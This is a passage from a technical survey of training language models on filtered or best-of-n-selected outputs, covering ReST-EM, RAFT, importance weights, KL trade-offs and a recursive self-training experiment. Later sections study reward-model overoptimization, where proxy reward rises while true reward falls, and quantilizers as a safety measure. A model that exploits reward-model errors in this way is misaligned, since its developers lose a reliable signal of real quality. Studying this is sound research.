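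The training set contained 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Google's PaLM 2 models generated 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each APPS problem. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise dominate. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 32 attempts produce about 29 correct solutions, but only one or two if it solves the problem 5% of the time. In this example, the cap reduces the imbalance from about 18:1 to about 6:1.

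The cap can't help a problem with no correct solutions. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 19% chance of producing no correct solution in 32 attempts. About 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems had at least one correct solution, so the filter dropped about a third of the problems.

In each round, ReST-EM uses the latest model to generate new data, then fine-tunes the original base model on it, whereas ReST continues training the latest model. In a direct comparison, the two approaches performed about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the base model did much better on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

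Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4. The larger model improved more even though it started higher. Solutions written by the model also made better training data than human ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 problems. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write.

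Most of the gain on MATH came from the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered accuracy on both new APPS problems and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting. The smaller size of APPS, which has less than a third as many problems as MATH, may have contributed.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether several rounds are better than one large one. On MATH, one round with three times as many samples reached 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three. The three rounds used the same total number of samples as the large one, so fresh samples from a better model appear to be more useful. The evidence is weak because variation between runs could account for part of the 1.6-point difference. Singh and colleagues attributed another result to such variation, when training on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower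 accuracy than training on 2,000.

A correctness filter can also pass solutions with wrong reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. Singh and colleagues tried showing the model the correct answer to a hard problem and having it write a solution leading to that answer, a technique from the earlier method STaR. This greatly increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, so they left the technique out.

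The same kind of filter is still in use. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer in rounds, each of which restarts from the same base model and fine-tunes it on all the successful attempts collected so far. Filtered training reaches a plateau, so a final stage uses reinforcement learning to get past it.

### RAFT and policy gradients

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples responses, filters them and fine-tunes the current model once for each batch of prompts. Descriptions of the filter differ: Gulcehre and colleagues describe a fixed quantile of the current samples' rewards, while Singh and colleagues describe the top response for each prompt. Xiong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original RAFT, keep the responses with the highest reward for each prompt, which normally means all the correct ones when answers are simply right or wrong.

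If all four responses to a prompt are wrong, they tie for the highest reward, and a literal implementation of the last rule would train on all of them. Prompts with no correct response are common when few responses are sampled for each. With four samples, the model has an 81% chance of producing no correct answer to a problem it solves 5% of the time. A per-prompt rule therefore also needs an absolute threshold.

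In the tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier, RAFT nearly matched PPO and beat repeated rounds of DPO by 3.5 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, REINFORCE reached only 24.2%, compared with 25.9% for RAFT and 26.9% for PPO. REINFORCE trains on wrong answers with a reward of −1, which did more harm than good on this model.

Xiong and colleagues traced the harm to prompts with no correct answers. When they added GRPO's features to REINFORCE one at a time, removing prompts whose responses were all wrong gave the largest improvement. GRPO automatically ignores these prompts because all their responses have an advantage of zero. On its own, subtracting the mean reward did not raise the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. A version of REINFORCE that drops prompts with all-wrong or all-correct responses reached 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, each 0.1 points above GRPO. Much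 of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE therefore comes from filtering prompts.

Xiong and colleagues found that training only on correct answers reduced variety, but Singh and colleagues did not see this loss. After ReST-EM, the larger PaLM 2 model was more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k they tested, although the advantage was usually largest for a single attempt. Differences in procedure probably explain the contrasting results. ReST-EM ran for at most three rounds, sampled at least 32 solutions per problem and restarted from the base model each time. RAFT sampled four per problem and kept training the same model for hundreds of iterations, which left far more room for its output to narrow.

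*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some indirect support for training on the base model's own samples. It finds that reinforcement learning mostly changes which word the model chooses at a few uncertain points, from among words the base model already favoured. Fine-tuning at those points alone matched or beat full reinforcement learning on mathematics, at a small fraction of the training cost. However, this method contrasts good samples with bad ones, so it uses information that a filter discards.

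### Filtered training as a lower bound

As mentioned earlier, training on successful responses maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive the bound as follows. Write p for the distribution that generated the samples, q for the model in training, and r for a reward of 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 otherwise. The model's expected reward is

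J = average of r · (q/p),

where the average runs over responses from p. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting q/p in place of x gives

J ≥ average of r · (1 + log(q/p)).

Since p is fixed, training can change only one term on the right-hand side, the average of r · log q. Responses that fail contribute nothing to this average, so it equals the pass rate times the average log-probability of the responses that pass. Ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered data maximises this quantity.

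The bound is exact at the start of training, when q = p. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) concludes from this that a model that raises the bound above its starting value must also have raised the expected reward. The bound loosens as q/p moves away from 1. If a quarter of the samples pass and the model learns to produce only those, q/p is 4 for each of them. The expected reward is then 1, but the bound is only 0.25 · (1 + log 4), or about 0.60. With a pass rate of 1%, the bound would be about 0.06.

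A loose bound does no harm in this case, because a model that always passes cannot do better. It matters when the same choice sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 half the time and one that always does. A player who pulls them equally often has an expected reward of 0.75. Two-thirds of the successful pulls are of the reliable lever, so a model trained on them pulls it two-thirds of the time. Its expected reward is about 0.83, compared with 1 for always pulling the reliable lever.

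Gulcehre and colleagues mention the same danger, that a threshold can favour choices whose outcomes vary widely, but their translation task has no random outcomes. A given solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, but a habit such as guessing works on some problems and fails on others, and the filter keeps the lucky guesses.

### Importance weights

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by introducing a third distribution, m, which the developer is free to choose. The same inequality, applied to q/m, gives

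J ≥ average of (m/p) · r · (1 + log(q/m)).

This bound is exact when q = m. The developer therefore sets m to a recent copy of the model and updates it from time to time. The training data are still the filtered responses, but each one now has the weight m/p, the factor by which its probability has changed since sampling. Qin and Springenberg call the method importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT.

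In the lever example, the model pulls the reliable lever two-thirds of the time after the first stage. The reliable lever's weight is then (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and the other lever's is 2/3. The filtered data already contain twice as many reliable pulls, so weighting raises the ratio to 4 to 1, and the expected reward rises to 0.9. Each further update doubles the odds again. The weights make the old data look as if the current model had generated them, so every update of m replaces a round of sampling, but they cannot add responses that the original sample lacked.

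The drawback is that the weights can become enormous, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If training makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the response's weight is about 21,000. The weights also reinforce themselves, as in dynamic fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues, in their paper on anchored fine-tuning, derive the same bound and treat m as fixed during each update, but m still changes with the model over time. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights by clipping or smoothing them. Xiong and colleagues found that adding importance weights to RAFT without clipping made it worse than plain RAFT.

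Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 carefully selected solutions written by a stronger model. They compared the result with s1.1, which was trained on the same data with ordinary fine-tuning. Budget forcing lengthens a model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" where the reasoning would otherwise end. The AIME 2025 scores come from Qin and Springenberg's model card.

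| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 I (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7 | – | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 60.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Importance-weighted | 66.7 | 53.3 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. On the first AIME 2025 exam, which has 15 problems, the weighted model solved one fewer. These differences are too small to show that the weights help.

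The test also departs from the theory because Qin and Springenberg did not have the stronger model's probabilities and used the untrained Qwen model in place of p. Their printed formula for the weights is also a problem, because it adds at least 0.02 to the log-weight for every token, so a response of 5,000 tokens would start with a weight of at least e^100. If the experiments averaged over tokens instead, all the weights would lie between 1.02 and 1.20, and the method would hardly differ from ordinary fine-tuning.

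Simulated robots provided a cleaner test because the data came with graded rewards. Qin and Springenberg combined several thresholds by copying the top 10% of attempts into the training set, then the top 5% again and the top 2% once more, so the top 2% counted three times. For the four responses, thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would give weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With enough thresholds, this method can approximate any weight that rises with the score.

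| Task, mixed-quality data | One threshold | Three thresholds | Three thresholds and importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| Hopper | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Walker2d | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 |

The extra thresholds helped on all three tasks, while importance weights made a clear difference only on Walker2d. On data from expert controllers, all three versions scored about the same, probably because nearly all the attempts were already good.

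A later method limits the change in each token's probability instead of weighting whole responses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows the clipping rule from PPO. A token stops contributing to training once it is more than 1.28 times as likely as under a recent copy of the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematics solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an average of 48.0% on mathematics but lowered the instruction-following score from 73.9% to 54.4%. The proximal method reached 47.0% on mathematics and 73.0% on instruction following. They also tried importance weights in the style of Qin and Springenberg, applied to each token and clipped at 0.2 and 1.8. Training progressed similarly but ended with lower performance than the proximal method.

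## Reward gain against divergence from the base model

Two selection rules are only comparable if they select equally strongly. One way to ensure this is to set every rule so that its output has the same mean score percentile, which is also its win rate against the base model, and then measure how far each rule has moved the output. For a mean percentile of 0.8, four such rules are:

- best-of-4
- a filter that keeps the top 40% of responses
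- an exponential tilt on percentile scores with T = 0.208
- a linear rule, whose density ratio is zero up to the 40th percentile and then rises in a straight line

### Four rules at the same mean percentile

Each rule can be described by a curve of density ratio against the percentile u, and all the measures can be computed from that curve. The mean squared ratio is the average of the curve's squared height under the base model, and the largest ratio is the curve's highest point.

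For best-of-4, the ratio is 4u³, which reaches its maximum of 4 at u = 1. The KL divergence is log 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats, and the average of the squared ratio, 16u⁶, is 16/7, or 2.29.

The filter has a ratio of 2.5 for the responses it keeps, so its KL divergence is log 2.5, or 0.916 nats. Its mean squared ratio is 0.4 · 2.5², which is also 2.5.

With b = 1/T, the ratio for the tilt is b·exp(bu)/(exp(b) − 1), and the mean percentile is 1/(1 − exp(−b)) − 1/b, which equals 0.8 when b is about 4.80. At that value of b, the KL divergence is 0.617 nats, by the formula given earlier for percentile scores. The mean squared ratio, (b/2)·(exp(b) + 1)/(exp(b) − 1), is 2.44, and the largest ratio, b/(1 − exp(−b)), is 4.84.

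A linear rule over the top share w has a mean percentile of 1 − w/3, so a mean of 0.8 requires w = 0.6. The rule's KL divergence is log(2/w) − 1/2, its mean squared ratio is 4/(3w), and its largest ratio is 2/w.

The table collects the results, which are calculations from these formulas and not measurements on a language model.

| Rule | KL (nats) | Mean squared ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
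| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Top 40% | 0.916 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| Exponential tilt, T = 0.208 | 0.617 | 2.44 | 4.84 |
| Linear over the top 60% | 0.704 | 2.22 | 3.33 |

Of all possible rules, the tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the base model for a given reward gain, the linear rule has the smallest mean squared ratio, and the filter has the smallest maximum ratio. A claim that a method has the best trade-off therefore means little unless the measure is stated.

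For a given mean percentile, the tilt has the lowest KL divergence, by the same argument that produced the tilted distribution, with the percentile as the reward. The same argument shows that the mean squared ratio is lowest when the ratio is a straight line in u, set to zero where the line would be negative. At a mean percentile of 2/3 the line is exactly 2u, so best-of-2 is optimal on this measure. If no response may become more than M times as likely, the mean percentile is highest when the best responses get the full factor M until their probabilities sum to 1, which is a filter. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a related result, that maximising expected proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of the density ratio above M keeps exactly the top 1/M of responses.

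The quantities in the last two columns affect how much harm reward-model errors can do, and they also measure how inefficiently the samples are used. Dividing the number of samples by the mean squared ratio gives the effective sample size, so 100 scored responses with these weights are equivalent to 44, 40, 41 and 45 equally weighted ones, in the order of the table. Splitting the 100 into groups of four and keeping each winner would leave 25. Weighting all 100 by 4u³ targets the same distribution and wastes fewer samples.

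The largest ratio is the average number of samples per answer under the exact accept-or-reject method described earlier. For the filter, that method means sampling until a response passes, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. The filter takes 2.5 samples on average to reach a mean percentile of 0.8, while best-of-4 always takes four. With an average of four samples, the filter would reach 0.875. It therefore needs less computation than best-of-n to reach the same mean percentile, although it diverges more from the base model. However, the developer must know the cut-off for each prompt, and the number of attempts has no upper limit, although fewer than 1% of prompts would need more than ten at a mean percentile of 0.8.

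The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the divergence of the base model from best-of-n as n − 1 − log n, which is 1.61 nats for n = 4. The divergence is 0.82 nats for the tilt and infinite for the filter and the linear rule, because those two never produce some responses that the base model can give.

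### Equal percentiles, unequal rewards

Percentiles ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If the scores are spread evenly, the four rules give the same gain in raw reward. Otherwise the gain depends on which part of the range each rule favours.

Two score distributions show how much this matters. In the first, scores follow an exponential distribution, with most responses near the minimum and a long tail of high-scoring ones. The second is its mirror image, with most responses near the maximum and a long tail of low-scoring ones. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the table gives each rule's gain over the base model's mean score.

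| Rule | Long tail of excellent responses | Long tail of terrible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Top 40% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Exponential tilt on percentiles | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Linear over the top 60% | 1.01 | 0.76 |

The order of the methods reverses completely. The tilt gives the best responses the most weight, which helps when they are far better than the rest. It also leaves a little probability on the worst responses, which hurts when they are terrible. The filter removes the worst responses but doesn't favor excellent responses over good ones.

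Mroueh proves that if the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the mean score by more than σ·√(2·KL). At best-of-4's divergence of 0.636 nats, this limit is 1.13σ. If the scores are normal, a tilt on the raw scores reaches the limit, and best-of-4 gains 1.03σ, or 91% of it. With the long upper tail of the first example, a tilt on the raw scores with the same divergence would gain 1.59, so best-of-4 gets 68% of the possible gain.

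Heavier tails also make additional samples more valuable. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe tails by a parameter θ, which is 2 for normal-like scores, 1 for exponential ones and less than 1 for heavy tails. The expected top score among n samples grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and they show that this rate is exact for a standard family of heavy-tailed distributions. Best-of-64 can therefore have the same mean percentile, 0.98, under two reward models but very different raw gains.

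### How close best-of-n is to optimal

Gui and colleagues ask which distribution has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model. They avoid raw reward because a reward model trained on pairwise preferences learns only which response is better. Any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order fits those preferences equally well but can change which method has the highest average reward.

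Tilting on percentiles gives the highest possible win rate at a given divergence, and best-of-n comes very close to it. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n has a win rate of 66.7% and the tilt has 67.6%. It falls to about 0.4 percentage points at n = 4 and keeps shrinking as n grows. A selective filter, by contrast, always diverges about 0.3 nats more than the tilt at the same win rate.

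The proof assumes continuous scores and no ties. Gui and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a prompt usually has a vast number of possible responses. Beirami and colleagues treat the discrete case, with finitely many responses that all have different scores. They prove that n/(n+1) is only an upper bound on the win rate in this case. If no response has a probability above δ, the win rate falls short of this bound by at most (n − 1)δ/2, which is negligible for long answers. But with two equally likely responses, the win rate cannot exceed 75%, however large n is.

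Beirami and colleagues also compare the rules on a model with three responses, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-3 has a win rate of 68.3% at a divergence of 0.32 nats, and the best possible rate at that divergence is 69.1%. A filter that removes the worst response has a lower win rate, 65%, and a higher divergence, 0.36 nats. (These win rates use mean percentiles of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95 for the three responses, which follow from the paper's definition. The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95.) Their evidence that best-of-n is nearly optimal for every discrete model consists of examples such as this one, and they do not prove it.

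Both papers use the same score to select the response and to determine which response wins. The results therefore describe how efficiently best-of-n optimizes a given score, whether or not that score is a good one. They don't apply to raw reward, as the long-tailed example shows. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong goal when scores have an absolute scale, because a large win should then count for more than a small one.

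KL divergence may also miss changes that users would notice. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. Their method, BoNBoN, combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best response with a loss that compares the best and worst. This loss trains the model to raise the log-odds of the best response over the worst by 18.2 relative to the base model, the average increase expected of a model that matches best-of-8. Fine-tuning on the best response alone produced only a marginal improvement. Direct preference optimization and a related method reached similar win rates to BoNBoN in some settings but nearly doubled the average response length, a large change that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

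### What softening adds

Best-of-n is already close to the frontier for win rate, so a softer rule can improve on it only slightly by that measure. At the same mean percentile, a tilt diverges from the base model by 0.173 nats, compared with 0.193 for best-of-2. The difference is about the same at n = 4 but only 0.002 nats at n = 16.

The main benefit of softening is continuous control. For instance, a mean percentile of 0.6 lies between n = 1 and n = 2, and a tilt reaches it at T of about 0.81, with a divergence of 0.06 nats. A developer could also reach it without soft weights, at almost the same divergence, by using best-of-2 for a random 60% of requests and a single sample for the rest. Best-of-Poisson, described by Khalaf and colleagues, extends this randomization to stronger selection.

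Softening can improve the frontier itself when the raw scores are meaningful. The three-outcome example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* and the long upper tail above are both examples; in the latter, a tilt on raw scores could gain 1.59 instead of 1.08. But that gain is hard to achieve in practice because it depends on extremely rare responses with enormous weights, and a batch of ordinary size will usually contain none of them. These responses also make the tilt's ratio unbounded and its mean square infinite.

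### Repeated rounds

When a developer selects responses, trains on them and repeats the process with the new model, the effects of selection multiply. If training reproduces the selected distribution exactly each time, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16, because each of the four candidates in the second round is equivalent to the best of four original samples. A third round makes this best-of-64. Similarly, three rounds of keeping the top 40% leave the top 6.4% of the original distribution, because 0.4³ = 0.064.

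The result of repeated tilting depends on how the developer computes the percentiles. If each response keeps its percentile among the original base model's responses, the scores are fixed, so three rounds at T = 0.208 are equivalent to one round at a third of that temperature, 0.069. If the developer recomputes the percentiles from the current model's outputs each round, selection is much stronger.

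| Three rounds of | Equivalent single step | Mean percentile | KL from original base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| Top 40% | Top 6.4% | 0.968 | 2.75 |
| Tilt, base percentiles kept | Tilt, T = 0.069 | 0.931 | 1.67 |
| Tilt, ranked again each round | – | 0.987 | 3.44 |

After one round of the tilt, the median response is at about the 86th percentile of the base model. On the fixed scale, it is only 0.14 below the best response, compared with 0.5 at the start, so another round at the same temperature has much less effect. Ranking the responses again spreads their scores over the full range from 0 to 1. Best-of-n and quantile filters do this automatically because they only compare responses from the current model. An absolute threshold stays fixed, so further rounds have no effect once every response passes it.

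In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) use the multiplication rule to avoid large batches. Their method trains a model to imitate best-of-n of an earlier copy of itself, then updates the copy and repeats. By the multiplication rule, three rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-64, but they take 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. On a summarisation task, they compared repeated rounds at n = 2 and n = 4 with single targets of n = 4, 8 and 16. The reward levelled off for each single target but kept rising with repeated rounds, though both approaches gave essentially the same reward at a given KL divergence. Repetition therefore takes fewer samples to move along the same curve.

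Repeated selection has no natural stopping point. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) shows that when people choose one response from a large pool with probability proportional to exp(r), each round of retraining approaches a tilt of the current model with an effective T of 1. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that the expected reward rises under this retraining while its variance vanishes. If the four responses from the earlier examples are equally likely at first, ten rounds at T = 1 cut the variance of the score from 0.115 to 0.006.

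One remedy is to mix responses from a fixed reference, such as the base model, into every round's training data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that the process is stable if the reference makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture, where K is the number of candidates in each choice. For K = 4, this guarantee requires more than three-quarters of the training data to come from the reference.

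A calculation for best-of-4 suggests that the condition is not just an artefact of the proof. If half of each round's data comes from the base model, endless repetition puts 46% of the output at the very top of the score range. If three-quarters does, no such spike forms, but the mean percentile never exceeds 0.6, which is lower than a single round of best-of-2 achieves without mixing. Heavy mixing therefore keeps the process stable but removes most of the effect of selection.

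### An experiment with recursive self-training

These calculations assume that each new model fits its data exactly. Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to clean up files on a computer, using only successful attempts as training data. An attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5% of the disposable files, left the protected files intact and kept the system usable.

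In each round, Ng and Dodgson trained a new adapter, a small set of additional parameters, on the same frozen base model. The training data combined 500 examples that stayed the same in every round with up to three recent collections of successful attempts, each with a target size of 1,000 examples. Information therefore passed from one round to the next only through the data.

They compared four training objectives:

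- ordinary fine-tuning
- ordinary fine-tuning with an anchor, a penalty on the KL divergence of the base model from the new one
- dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token by the model's current probability for it
- anchored fine-tuning, which combines the token weights with the anchor

Each objective had three runs, which started from three different datasets. The table gives the average success rate on 200 test items.

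| Objective | Round 6 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | Stopped |
| Ordinary with anchor | 3.0 | Stopped |
| Dynamic | 22.2 | 40.8 (two runs) |
| Anchored (token weights and anchor) | 61.5 | 92.3 |

All runs without token weights stopped between rounds 6 and 8 because the models no longer succeeded often enough to supply new data. Dynamic fine-tuning improved quickly and then became erratic. One of its runs solved all 200 items in round 5 and none in round 6. All three runs with both components completed ten rounds and ended with success rates between 84.5% and 100%.

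The anchor alone made no difference, and token weights alone helped only for a while. Ng and Dodgson suggest that the combination works because token weights shrink the pull of training tokens to which the model gives a low probability, while the anchor keeps its full strength. They set the anchor's coefficient to 0.1. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the anchor then has about a ninth of the weight of the training example, but for a token with a probability of 0.01 it has ten times the weight. Without token weights, it has a tenth of the weight for every token. The combined objective therefore limits learning from unusual examples much more than from familiar ones. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

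A model can also fail while staying close to the base model. On the 500 fixed examples, the models trained with ordinary fine-tuning diverged little from the base model, with or without the anchor. But over the first four rounds, the base model gave lower and lower probabilities to the data they collected. A KL divergence measured on a fixed set of prompts can miss this drift.

Much of the failure was reversible. Ng and Dodgson trained new adapters on the data from round 6 of dynamic fine-tuning, where the models had averaged 22.2%. The new adapters reached 66.8% with anchored fine-tuning and 54.2% even with ordinary fine-tuning. Anchored fine-tuning on data from the ordinary fine-tuning runs reached only 29.3%. Runs that switched from dynamic to anchored fine-tuning in round 3 ended at 93.8%, about the same as runs that used anchored fine-tuning throughout.

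A high success rate did not guarantee variety. In the final round, one anchored run used the same code for all 200 items, while the other two produced 111 and 125 different final scripts. The success criterion was also easy to meet. In round 6, the anchored models removed only 18% of the disposable files on average. Because the filter counts removing 5% and removing 50% as equal successes, it does not directly reward removing more.

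The experiment covers one model and one task, and every run used the same training seed. A single-round test on fictional documents produced a different ranking, in which the anchor alone gave the best likelihood on questions about those documents. The results are strong evidence that the training objective can determine whether repeated filtering succeeds, but weaker evidence that this combination is best for other models or tasks.

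## What each rule does with reward-model error

Selection always raises the proxy reward, but it raises the true reward only while the reward model is roughly right about the responses it scores highest. The harm from the model's errors depends on how strongly a rule selects, how it spreads weight over the top scores, and which responses the model scores wrongly.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

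Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how selection eventually lowers the true reward, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this model compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. The large model's score served as the true reward, and a small model's score served as the proxy.

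Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Under best-of-n, the gain in true reward closely followed

true gain = d · (a − b·d),

where a is the initial slope and b measures how quickly errors eat into the gain. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d · (a − b·log d), with different values of a and b. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

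Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in true reward, so Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't raise the true reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

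Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the share of any proxy gain that is real equals

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

When the reward model's error and the true reward have equal variances, half of every gain in the model's score is a gain in true reward. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective but never makes it harmful. Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

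These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for √(log M).

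When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, the fit was nearly the same, at 0.991. This shows that the peak grows with data in the same way under both rules, though its height may differ.

### When the top scores are wrong

We can separate the effect of a rule's shape from that of its strength by setting the filter, the linear rule, best-of-n and the exponential tilt to the same mean percentile of 0.8, as in the previous section. Suppose the top 1% of proxy scores all belong to bad responses. The filter makes each of these responses 2.5 times as likely, so it picks one 2.5% of the time. Best-of-4 picks one whenever at least one of its four samples is in that top 1%, which has probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

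| Rule | Errors picked if they are the top 1% | Errors picked if they are 1% near the 80th percentile | Highest mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.859 |
| Linear | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.839 |
| Best-of-n | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.814 |
| Exponential tilt | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.806 |

The filter does best when the errors have the highest scores, because it gives the top response no more weight than any other it keeps. If the same number of errors lie near the 80th percentile, the ranking of the rules reverses. The first case matters more for overoptimization, since stronger selection concentrates on the highest scores.

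The last column again treats the top 1% of responses as errors. An error has a true score of 0, any other response has a true score equal to its percentile, and each rule is set to the strength that gives the highest mean true score. At these settings, the filter keeps the top 14% and best-of-n uses 9 or 10 samples. The rules rank in the same order as at a fixed mean percentile. Raising n further lowers the mean true score, which for best-of-64 is 0.51, barely above the base model's 0.49.

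The calculation also shows that softening best-of-n at a fixed n helps because it selects less strongly. With 16 samples, the hard rule picks an error 14.9% of the time. Soft best-of-16 on percentile scores, at a T of about 0.21, picks one about 4% of the time, but the mean percentile falls from 0.94 to just under 0.8. Best-of-4 picks errors about as rarely, with a slightly higher mean percentile and a quarter of the samples. Exponential weights are not robust in themselves, and at equal selection strength they pick the most errors from the top of the range.

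A low KL divergence does not indicate that a rule is safe from reward-model error. Among these four rules, the tilt has the lowest divergence and the filter has the highest.

### The guarantee behind filtering

A filter that keeps the top share α makes no response more than 1/α times as likely as before. The same limit holds for any group of responses, and for the average of any cost that is never negative:

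average cost after filtering ≤ (1/α) × average cost under the base model.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based a proposal for safer AI agents on this fact. Her agent, a quantilizer, picks an action at random from the top share of a base distribution instead of taking the one with the highest expected utility. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

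The developer doesn't need to know what the errors are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states the guarantee's assumption that the cost function is unknown but its average under the base distribution has a known limit. Any rule with a maximum density ratio has a guarantee of the same form, but at a mean percentile of 0.8 the filter's factor of 2.5 is the lowest of the four. The guarantee also holds for small batches. For example, picking at random from the best 4 of 10 samples makes no response more than 2.5 times as likely as under the base distribution.

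The strength of the guarantee depends on how often the base model's responses are harmful. If 0.1% are harmful, at most 1% are harmful after keeping the top 10%. If 10% are harmful, the limit is 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect the first case: people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This is less reassuring for a language model that often makes plausible mistakes, because a trained reward model may miss them too.

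MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing from the top 10% can make an option ten times as likely, and these factors multiply over successive choices, so ten choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. Repeated training has the same problem on a smaller scale. Keeping the top 40% can make an output 2.5 times as likely after one round and 15.6 times as likely after three.

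### Errors that are small on average

A developer may know the reward model's average error but have no idea which responses it gets wrong. This is the setting that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse. They measure error by ε, the square root of the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's responses. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average size of the error after selection is at most

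ε × √(mean squared density ratio).

At a mean percentile of 0.8, the factor multiplying ε is 1.49 for the linear rule, 1.51 for best-of-4, 1.56 for the tilt and 1.58 for the filter. The rules hardly differ, but the filter, which did best when the errors were at the top, does worst here. For best-of-n, the mean squared ratio is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n, so the possible error grows with √n.

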